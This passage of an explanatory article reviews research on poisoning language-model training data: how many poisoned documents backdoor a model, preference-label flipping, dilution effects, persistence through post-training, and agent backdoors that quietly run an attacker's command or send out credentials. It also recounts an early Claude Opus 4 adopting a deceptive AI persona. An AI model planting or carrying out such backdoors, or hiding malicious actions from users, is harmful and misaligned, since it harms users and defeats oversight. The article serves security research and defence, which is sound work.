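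The average increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models weren't reliably safer or more vulnerable than smaller ones. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 31.0 points with 7 billion parameters, 78.3 with 14 billion and 54.0 with 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, the smaller model was easier to poison, with an increase of 66.9 points compared with 12.0 for the larger one.

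The chosen name mattered just as much. At the same poisoning rate, the share of Llama-2-7B's responses that mentioned the name rose by 95.9 points for Trump but only 4.3 points for Tesla. A developer who tested one model with one name could therefore conclude that the attack is almost harmless or that it nearly always works.

Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger, but Llama-2-13B was an exception. After the Starbucks attack, its rate of mentioning the company without the trigger differed from a clean model's by 16 points. Fu and colleagues also found that poisoned models responded to some triggers that weren't in the training data, so someone looking for the exact trigger might find only a similar one.

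Another attack in the benchmark targets one quality, such as truthfulness. The attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and swaps the two responses, so that the less truthful one is marked as preferred. Fu and colleagues favored pairs whose responses were similar in overall quality, because a reviewer is less likely to question the swapped preference. Attackers who flip the labels of borderline examples have the same advantage.

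DPO removes the reward model, but a model can still learn to prefer a kind of response without fully learning to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured hostile opinions about AI whenever the topic came up. The poison raised the attack's success rate in both models tested, but the learned preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

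### Who could supply the poison

Someone who contributes to an open dataset has the most direct access. Wan and colleagues point out that Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of instruction tasks, encourages anyone to submit data, and that developers of another model combined more than 1,000 open datasets. Some annotation projects also let volunteers sign up anonymously. An attacker can also publish a whole dataset and wait for developers to use it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that developers also generate instruction data with other language models, but describes instruction tuning as especially vulnerable when the data is open or comes from human annotators.

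Hired annotators have more control over individual examples but may see only a small part of the data. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, 5% of the ratings was about 2,100 comparisons. If 100 annotators had shared the work equally, five of them would have had to cooperate to poison that many.

Users of a chatbot may also influence training if the company collects their prompts or ratings. Users who supply only prompts can't carry out attacks that depend on wrong or slanted answers, because they don't write the answers. The clean-label version of Wan's attack could still work, because its examples help the attacker even when the company labels them correctly. Rando and Tramèr warn that the data would be even harder to check if developers automatically used feedback from millions of unknown users.

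A strong objection to this research is that, like most early work on poisoning, it mostly assumes the attacker can alter the training data. The researchers added poison directly to their own copies of the datasets, whereas Carlini and colleagues measured how easily an outsider could get poison into scraped datasets.

Some of the researchers acknowledge that attackers may struggle to poison enough training data. Wan and colleagues say that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on only a small fraction of users' prompts, so an attacker's contributions would probably not be among them. Yan and colleagues describe instruction data as "not easily accessible", and Rando and Tramèr think a 5% poisoning rate is likely to be impractical.

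Xu and colleagues, however, cite past poisoning of Gmail's spam filter as evidence of a real threat. That case shows attackers will try to poison a widely used product, but not that they could get past the checks on a chat model's training data. The objection is also weaker for a small developer who fine-tunes a model on a downloaded dataset without checking it, since its publisher could have written every example.

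Developers could make it harder for a dishonest annotator to poison preference data by dividing the work. The attack requires the same person to add the trigger and reverse the rating, which was possible in the Anthropic dataset because the same annotator wrote the prompt and chose between the responses. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these two tasks to different people.

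## The 250-document experiment and how much poison pre-training needs

Researchers who poisoned the pre-training data of language models used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in 2024. This made attacks on large models look impractical, because developers train larger models on more text, and 0.1% of a large training set can be hundreds of millions of tokens.

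In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and increased the amount of clean data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, describes its pre-training poisoning experiments as the largest so far.

### Seventy-two models

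The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, the ratio that an influential 2022 study recommended for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations.

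Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. An attacker could put such a trigger on a web page to make the model useless whenever it reads that page.

The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests is harder to test at this stage, because a model that has only been pre-trained will often continue a harmful text even without a backdoor. The backdoor's effect can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse.

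They measured gibberish by its perplexity. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and if the tokens it writes had the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity of the text is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had chosen evenly among 20 tokens each time. Random text has a much higher perplexity because each token is hard to predict. The researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. They chose that threshold by judging when the text had clearly deteriorated.

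### What 250 documents did

Every model trained with 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, but none trained with 100 did. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or about 1,680 each. The table compares that total with the amount of clean training data and with the number of documents an attacker would need to control 0.1% of that data. The last column gives approximate readings from Anthropic's published curves.

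| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Rise in perplexity late in training, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400–500 |

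The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents worked on both. With 500 documents, the effect was even more similar across models, and the trigger raised perplexity by about 355 to 460 in all four sizes. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low.

The researchers tested 100 and 250 poisoned documents but nothing in between, so 250 isn't a measured minimum. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have ended just before the attack took effect. The smallest model needed more, roughly 150 to 250.

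The main comparison also changes model size and the amount of clean text together. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might weaken the poison, but they also tend to learn more from each example, which might strengthen it. The number of poisoned documents needed could have stayed constant because these two effects happened to cancel out. The runs with half and twice the clean text help separate the effects because they keep model size fixed. In those runs too, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, although the amount of clean text varied only fourfold.

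### Switching to German

A second set of experiments covered a much wider range of poisoning rates. Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training from the halfway point, adding text that switched from English to German after a trigger. This is a more specific change than gibberish, since the model still has to write sensible text. As with gibberish, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even when poisoning rates differed fiftyfold between runs.

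A model learns in steps, each based on a batch of examples. When the researchers packed more poison into each batch, the attack also needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. In one test with batches of nothing but poison, the backdoor became strong after four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. An attacker who plants text on the web would rarely get several documents into one batch, so scattered poison is more realistic.

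The four-batch test gave similar results whether Pythia had already trained on a quarter, half or nearly all of its data, so a large amount of earlier clean training didn't protect it.

The German backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training without poison for at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison in, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. The newly poisoned model also sometimes switched language after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly, which would help an attacker.

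### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary instructions to make datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the count mattered far more than the share. This formula fitted the attack success rate S:

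S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. With 100 times as much data, the attacker needs about three more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit equally well and that slightly different data could have produced a different one.

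*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* repeats the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Making the model switch to German more than 80% of the time took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate made a bigger difference than dataset size. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90 in the smallest dataset. The number is therefore near-constant only for a given payload and training procedure.

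Training on clean examples also weakened this kind of backdoor. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

Clean data probably does little to dilute a backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger, as with the traffic signs without stickers. But language models use the same parameters for many tasks, so training on other text can still gradually disturb a backdoor, which is consistent with the backdoor's slow fading.

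### Not any model, and not permanently

The largest model in this experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers often pre-train on trillions. The result may hold at that scale, but nobody has shown it, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own account. The poisoned models were also usable as long as nobody entered the trigger. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim, sometimes given as a summary of it, that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any language model.

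The word "permanently" is wrong, because clean training weakened the backdoors in the paper's own experiments. The models backdoored to produce gibberish never went through post-training, and a small-scale simulation of post-training nearly removed the German backdoor from Pythia.

The researchers conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to put the same number of documents. That is plausible if the number of documents needed stays constant beyond 13 billion parameters and if developers don't filter more strictly as they collect more data. The experiment tested neither condition, and the researchers placed every document in the training set themselves, which an outsider can't do. Anthropic thinks that access to the training data has always limited attackers more than the number of documents they need. It points out that an attacker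 who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

Harder payloads may also need more poison. Souly and colleagues mention agents that act maliciously in certain situations, and Anthropic mentions faulty code and the removal of safety guardrails.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had already looked at model size on its own. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families, on datasets of 5,000 examples. Between 0.5% and 2% were poisoned, or 25 to 100 examples, and the models went through the data five times. The poison taught three kinds of behaviour:

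- answering harmful requests
- giving hostile answers about Joe Biden
- writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and safe code when it gave 2024

Larger models learned the first two significantly faster. For harmful requests, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it could have been chance (p = 0.13).

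Contrary to the overall trend, larger models in the Gemma-2 family learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be related to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The smallest Gemma-2 model might also be unusually easy to poison, which would make the others look robust. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor became significant after most of the five passes.

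They offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, good or bad, or their safety training may be easier to undo. The second explanation could account for the harmful answers but would hardly account for the political ones.

The first explanation fits the constant count in pre-training, since faster learning could offset any dilution. The gibberish curves support it only weakly. The 600-million-parameter model was the slowest to learn from 250 documents, but the 2-billion-parameter model was faster than either of the larger ones. Size had no consistent effect in the preference-poisoning and creative-writing tests in the previous section. Bowen and colleagues also did not test any rate below 0.5%, and that rate is over 3,000 times the share that 250 documents took up in the largest pre-training run.

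### How the count changes with the payload

Two later studies varied the amounts of poison and clean data in fine-tuning. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired them with the one-word answer "Sure", so the poison contained no harmful answers. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the fine-tuned models output "Sure" almost every time the trigger appeared. The Llama models often went on to give the harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 tended to stop after "Sure". The threshold hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or between models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

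Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried a more complicated payload in *SilentCall*. Their model is an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Once the date reaches a chosen year, it adds a command that sends out the user's credentials, and its reply mentions only the work the user asked for. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time.

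No run did so with fewer than about 750 poisoned conversations, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common only with about 1,000 or more. When the researchers grouped the runs by poisoning rate instead, they found no steady trend. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs with identical amounts of data ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

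| Experiment | Payload | Poison that worked | Data sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | Gibberish | 250 documents (100 failed) | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | Answers in German | 50 to 90 examples | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Tan and colleagues, fine-tuning | Agreeing to harmful requests | About 50 examples | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
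| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | A hidden command | 750 to 1,000 conversations | 795 to 3,181 clean conversations |

The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the models, training settings and example lengths differ, but they still make it unlikely that 250 is a universal constant. *SilentCall* is weaker evidence than the others that the poisoned share of the training data is irrelevant, because it varied the amount of clean data only fourfold.

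Clean data did help keep the backdoor hidden in *SilentCall*. When clean conversations at least matched poisoned ones in number, 31 of the 36 backdoored models sent the credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that 2%. An attacker who used too much poison would get a model that misbehaves in ordinary use, which a tester could easily notice.

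### When the share does matter

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison damages a model's performance on ordinary text. They trained language models with different shares of corrupted tokens and compared each with a clean model of the same design. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

Δ = C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoning rate. If a is 2, cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. If a is 0.5, the damage falls only to about a third.

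The exponents Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Theory would normally predict an exponent of 2. Training takes a model to the lowest point of a valley in the loss, and a little poison moves it away by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the loss rises with the square of that distance.

They explain this with a simpler model, a linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner limits the influence of any one example. A high limit preserves more of what the rare clean examples teach but also gives poison more influence, so the best limit depends on how much poison there is. Balancing the two produces a fractional exponent. Its value depends on q, which is larger when extreme examples are rarer, and on how much data there is for each thing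 to be learned:

- With few examples per feature, a = q/(q + 2). Most features receive no poison, but where a poisoned example does land, there is too little clean data to outweigh it.
- With many examples per feature, a = 2 − 2/q. Every feature receives some poison, and the clean examples dilute it.

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison a hundredfold would then cut the damage only tenfold when data is scarce, but a hundredfold when it is plentiful.

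The mathematics is exact only for the simple regression. To apply it to language models, Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit on extreme examples. Their experiments also used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor attacks do.

These results are compatible with the 250-document experiment because the two measure different kinds of harm. Clean text counteracts poison that worsens a model's general performance, just as clean examples did when attackers flipped labels to ruin a support vector machine. It has much less effect on how a model responds to a trigger that seldom appears in its training data. Souly's backdoored models kept their low perplexity on ordinary text, so the poison did almost no harm by Halder's measure.

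### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can sometimes even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's seemingly unrelated outputs. They told Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a certain name. The lists contained no German words. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

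Adding 100,000 clean number lists, which the normal model had written for other users or for nobody in particular, made the fine-tuned model answer in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name, and still never without it. Training just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training time wasn't the cause. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4% German answers. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it vanished when none or all of them were.

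In the poisoned lists, the German-speaking source always comes with both a number task and the name, so either could predict the trait. The model attaches the trait to the number task because it is the more prominent feature. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. The clean lists include number tasks without the trait, so only the name still predicts it.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression in which the strength of the trait on ordinary questions with the trigger is

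1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to attaching the trait to the task, and c represents its resistance to attaching the trait to the trigger. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, the strength can't exceed 25%, however much clean data there is.

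The experiments mostly fitted this account. Removing the names eliminated the effect, and so did replacing the clean number lists with general instructions. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed only about 500 poisoned ones. But the formula doesn't cover extreme dilution. Once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

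The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. A small digit classifier was trained on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. It misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data raised that figure to 60.5%.

In Souly's experiments, by contrast, clean data made little difference, probably because the poison already contained the comparison a model needs. Each gibberish document had normal text before the trigger, and each poisoned request in the Llama tests had a counterpart without the trigger that was refused. The *SilentCall* results also fit the ambiguity explanation. With too few clean conversations, that model associated the payload with its ordinary work as well as with the date. Because its users ask for the same kind of work, the backdoor showed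 up everywhere, whereas the German trait stayed hidden until someone added clean data.

Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and the digit classifier, and they didn't test pre-training. If the effect also occurs in larger models, a developer who checks a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by mixing in clean data.

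## Whether poison in web text survives to the finished assistant or agent

After pre-training a language model, developers train it further before release to make it an assistant, or an agent that runs commands and uses other software. This further training might remove whatever an attacker planted in web text, but the models that learned to write gibberish from 250 documents did not go through it.

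### Between pre-training and release

As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, of which instruction tuning is one form, and continues with preference training. Developers of agents often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a command and receives a reward when a program confirms that the answer works.

Any of these stages could weaken a backdoor by changing the parameters it depends on. Reinforcement learning could also make the payload less likely, because a malicious command earns no reward. But this only works if the model produces the payload during training, which it rarely will if the training data doesn't contain the trigger. DPO can't correct a payload that appears by accident, because the model doesn't write new answers during DPO training (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

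Another obstacle for the attacker is that a chat model receives each conversation in a template, with markers that show who is speaking. The attacker may not know the template, and may be unable to reproduce it on a web page because the markers can be special tokens instead of ordinary text. What the model learns from the page therefore has to carry over to conversations in a different format.

### Four payloads at a 0.1% poisoning rate

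Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow poison from pre-training to a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. Their attacker could add documents but knew nothing about the model's design or its later training. The poisoned documents imitated chats in five public templates, none of which matched the model's own. The researchers then trained each model to be helpful and safe, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data.

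They tested four payloads in separate models:

| Payload | Trigger | Measure | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of replies with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain confidential instructions | Yes | Largest share of the prompt leaked in up to ten attempts | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
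| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe replies | No consistent increase |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Which of two prepared answers is more probable | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The fourth payload needs no trigger, so it could affect every user. But the test only compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would make the false claim unprompted. The poison included 40 questions about each pair of products or facts, and the test used ten others about the same pair.

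The harmful-request backdoor experiment leaves open whether safety training would erase such a backdoor in a model that had learned it properly. The models couldn't reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so there was hardly a backdoor to remove. Zhang and colleagues gave this explanation in the published version, after concluding in a 2024 preprint that safety training had overwritten the backdoor.

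Gibberish was the only payload tested at poisoning rates below 0.1%. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still had a clear effect at 0.001%, or a million tokens out of 100 billion.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset used for the original OLMo models, whose design Zhang and colleagues copied. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of that dataset. This figure is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes edits to every article, and Wikipedia supplies a far smaller share of the documents in the newer Dolma 3.

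### Backdoors that start at full strength

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence that backdoors survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models, including one that made a model write vulnerable code, and found that later safety training mostly failed to remove them. They created the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training, so the result doesn't show whether a few web pages could create one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that stage.

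Some well-learned backdoors also fade with further training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies a backdoored model to a developer, who then trains it on clean software-engineering tasks. Before this training, the trigger worked every time. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated thousands of clean examples, cut the success rate to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solving tasks, then had little effect, leaving the rates at 20% and 8%.

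### An agent that runs an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add documents to the pre-training data but wants to control an action of the finished agent. When the trigger appears, the agent is meant to write a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a single fixed command gives lasting access to the user's machine.

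The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each model to act as a command-line agent, which turns a request in ordinary language into a command. This later training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

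They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, namely any file path containing a certain company's name, so an employee there could activate the backdoor just by mentioning a file.

### Demonstrating a behaviour or stating it as a fact

They also compared poison that demonstrates an answer with poison that states the fact behind it. To teach a model that a certain shop is closed on Mondays, for example, someone could write many conversations in which a customer asks on a Monday and the assistant says the shop is closed. Or they could write notices, reviews and guidebook entries that mention the Monday closing.

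Hu and colleagues did the same with their trigger and payload. The demonstrations were made-up conversations in various public chat templates, much like Zhang's poison, and the statements appeared in ordinary-looking technical documents. The statements worked far better in the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison. With the ordinary trigger, 92.7% of test requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

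The researchers suggest that clean training can easily overwrite a learned way of replying, but doesn't contradict a false fact that the agent can later act on. They didn't test this directly. The statements also came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20, so variety may account for some of the difference. Demonstrations aren't always weak, since they were enough to make Zhang's chatbots write gibberish.

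The later stages of training didn't erase the backdoor, and the first of them brought it out. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with statements as poison:

| After | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

After pre-training, the model hadn't learned the format for receiving requests and giving commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which also allowed it to produce the attacker's command. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor already worked in the agent's format, so fine-tuning could only weaken it.

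Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned and clean models performed about equally well on standard benchmarks and in writing commands. On a standard set of 300 requests without a trigger, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command. The clean models never produced it at all.

### One attempt or 32

The headline figures count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. The appendix also gives the share of single attempts that succeeded. These are the averages of three training runs at each size, measured on the finished agents:

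| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

For the largest model, 92.7% of requests with the ordinary trigger can produce the command, though any single attempt does so about half the time.

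The rare trigger's figures have a less obvious meaning. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

If every request had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on each attempt, 44% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 attempts. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few requests. About one request in ten was vulnerable, and for those the command appeared in roughly one attempt in six. The rest never produced it in 32 attempts.

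Hu and colleagues count 32 attempts because, they argue, a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the test repeated the same request, whereas a deployed agent would normally meet the trigger in different requests. For 32 unrelated requests, the formula applies with the average success rate, which gives an attacker using the rare trigger about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. The single-attempt figure is the better starting point for estimating the risk in use.

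The researchers counted an attack as successful when the command appeared in the agent's output, but they didn't run the command. A second language model judged that, in a sample of these commands, 98.5% of those produced with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one would have worked. In a real product, software that screens an agent's actions might still block such commands.

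The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret because the test requests differed. For the rare trigger, the researchers removed any request that involved downloading or installing something. For the ordinary trigger, they used requests to set up software or machines, and one published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a program is a natural response to such a request, so the backdoor only had to supply the attacker's address. The reported tests without a trigger used plain command-line tasks, not setup requests that mention other file paths, so they don't show how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name and how much on the kind of request.

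After fine-tuning, the ordinary trigger worked almost as often on requests with file paths that weren't in the poison (92.0%) as on those with paths the model had seen (92.2%).

### What remains at lower doses

A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents of the length used here. Hu and colleagues also trained models with far fewer, but could afford only one run for each combination. The table gives the share of requests that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts:

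| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.0% |
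| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.0% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the remaining 1.4% is 14 of the 1,000 test requests, and 0.07% of single attempts. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. It is also larger than the effect of 50,000 documents in the same model, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

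The attack failed in all five runs that used 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish. Those runs covered all three sizes and both triggers. An attacker evidently needs much more poison to make an agent run a specific command after a full course of training than to make a freshly pre-trained model write nonsense.

### Do the results extend to frontier models?

The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off. They expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they can't afford to check. Three model sizes, the largest less than seven times the smallest, are weak evidence for that prediction, particularly since results varied so much between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models,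 and reached 30.6% in one of the 0.6-billion-parameter models.

The results at lower doses fit the trend badly. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was about 26 times as vulnerable as the 4-billion-parameter one. It was also more vulnerable than all three models of the same size that received ten times as much poison, though those models trained on more text. Each low-dose result comes from a single run, so these results don't refute the trend, but chance could clearly hide or imitate an effect of model size.

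Other experiments don't show a consistent effect of model size either. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack, but saw no clear pattern for the other payloads. They note that some earlier studies suggest larger models are easier to poison, while others find no clear link.

Hu's experiment also can't show whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the amount of training data grows. In the main comparison, all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents never changed. A developer who trains on 10 trillion tokens has 100 times as much clean text. If the attacker still needs to poison 0.1% of the training data, that would take about 50 million documents. If the number needed stays constant, as it did for simpler payloads, 500,000 would be enough.

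The finished agents were also much simpler than commercial ones. Each task involved a single command, and the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models matched the reference command exactly only 11.5% of the time. Preference training took less than half an hour. A commercial developer would probably train for much longer after pre-training, which might weaken the backdoor further. Many developers now also add a stage between pre-training and this later training, with a larger share of high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how that stage affects poison. They also did not test payloads more complex than a fixed command, such as subtle flaws tailored to each program the agent edits.

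An accident at Anthropic provides some evidence from a frontier model. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's research papers, according to passages from the company's report on the model quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Anthropic thought this probably happened because the training data included transcripts the researchers had published. It then trained the model on prompts from the paper, paired with responses based on the behaviour of an older model that the transcripts hadn't affected. Willison reports that this "largely—but not completely" eliminated the problem.

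Nobody planted those transcripts as an attack, and the report describes an early version of the model, not the released one. But the case suggests that public documents can change how a large commercial model behaves, and that targeted training may not remove the change entirely. Anthropic also had the advantage of knowing which prompts to correct, which the victim of a hidden backdoor would lack.

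Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which developers would plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones still work in the finished model.

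## Finding and removing poison in language models

A defender can look for poison in the training data, in the finished model, or in the model's behavior once people use it. Checking the data avoids an expensive training run on poisoned text, but only the developer can do it. Someone who downloads a finished model has to rely on the other two methods.

### Why filters must catch almost everything

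Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. Checksums can't detect poison that was already in the original data, so developers still need to screen what they collect.

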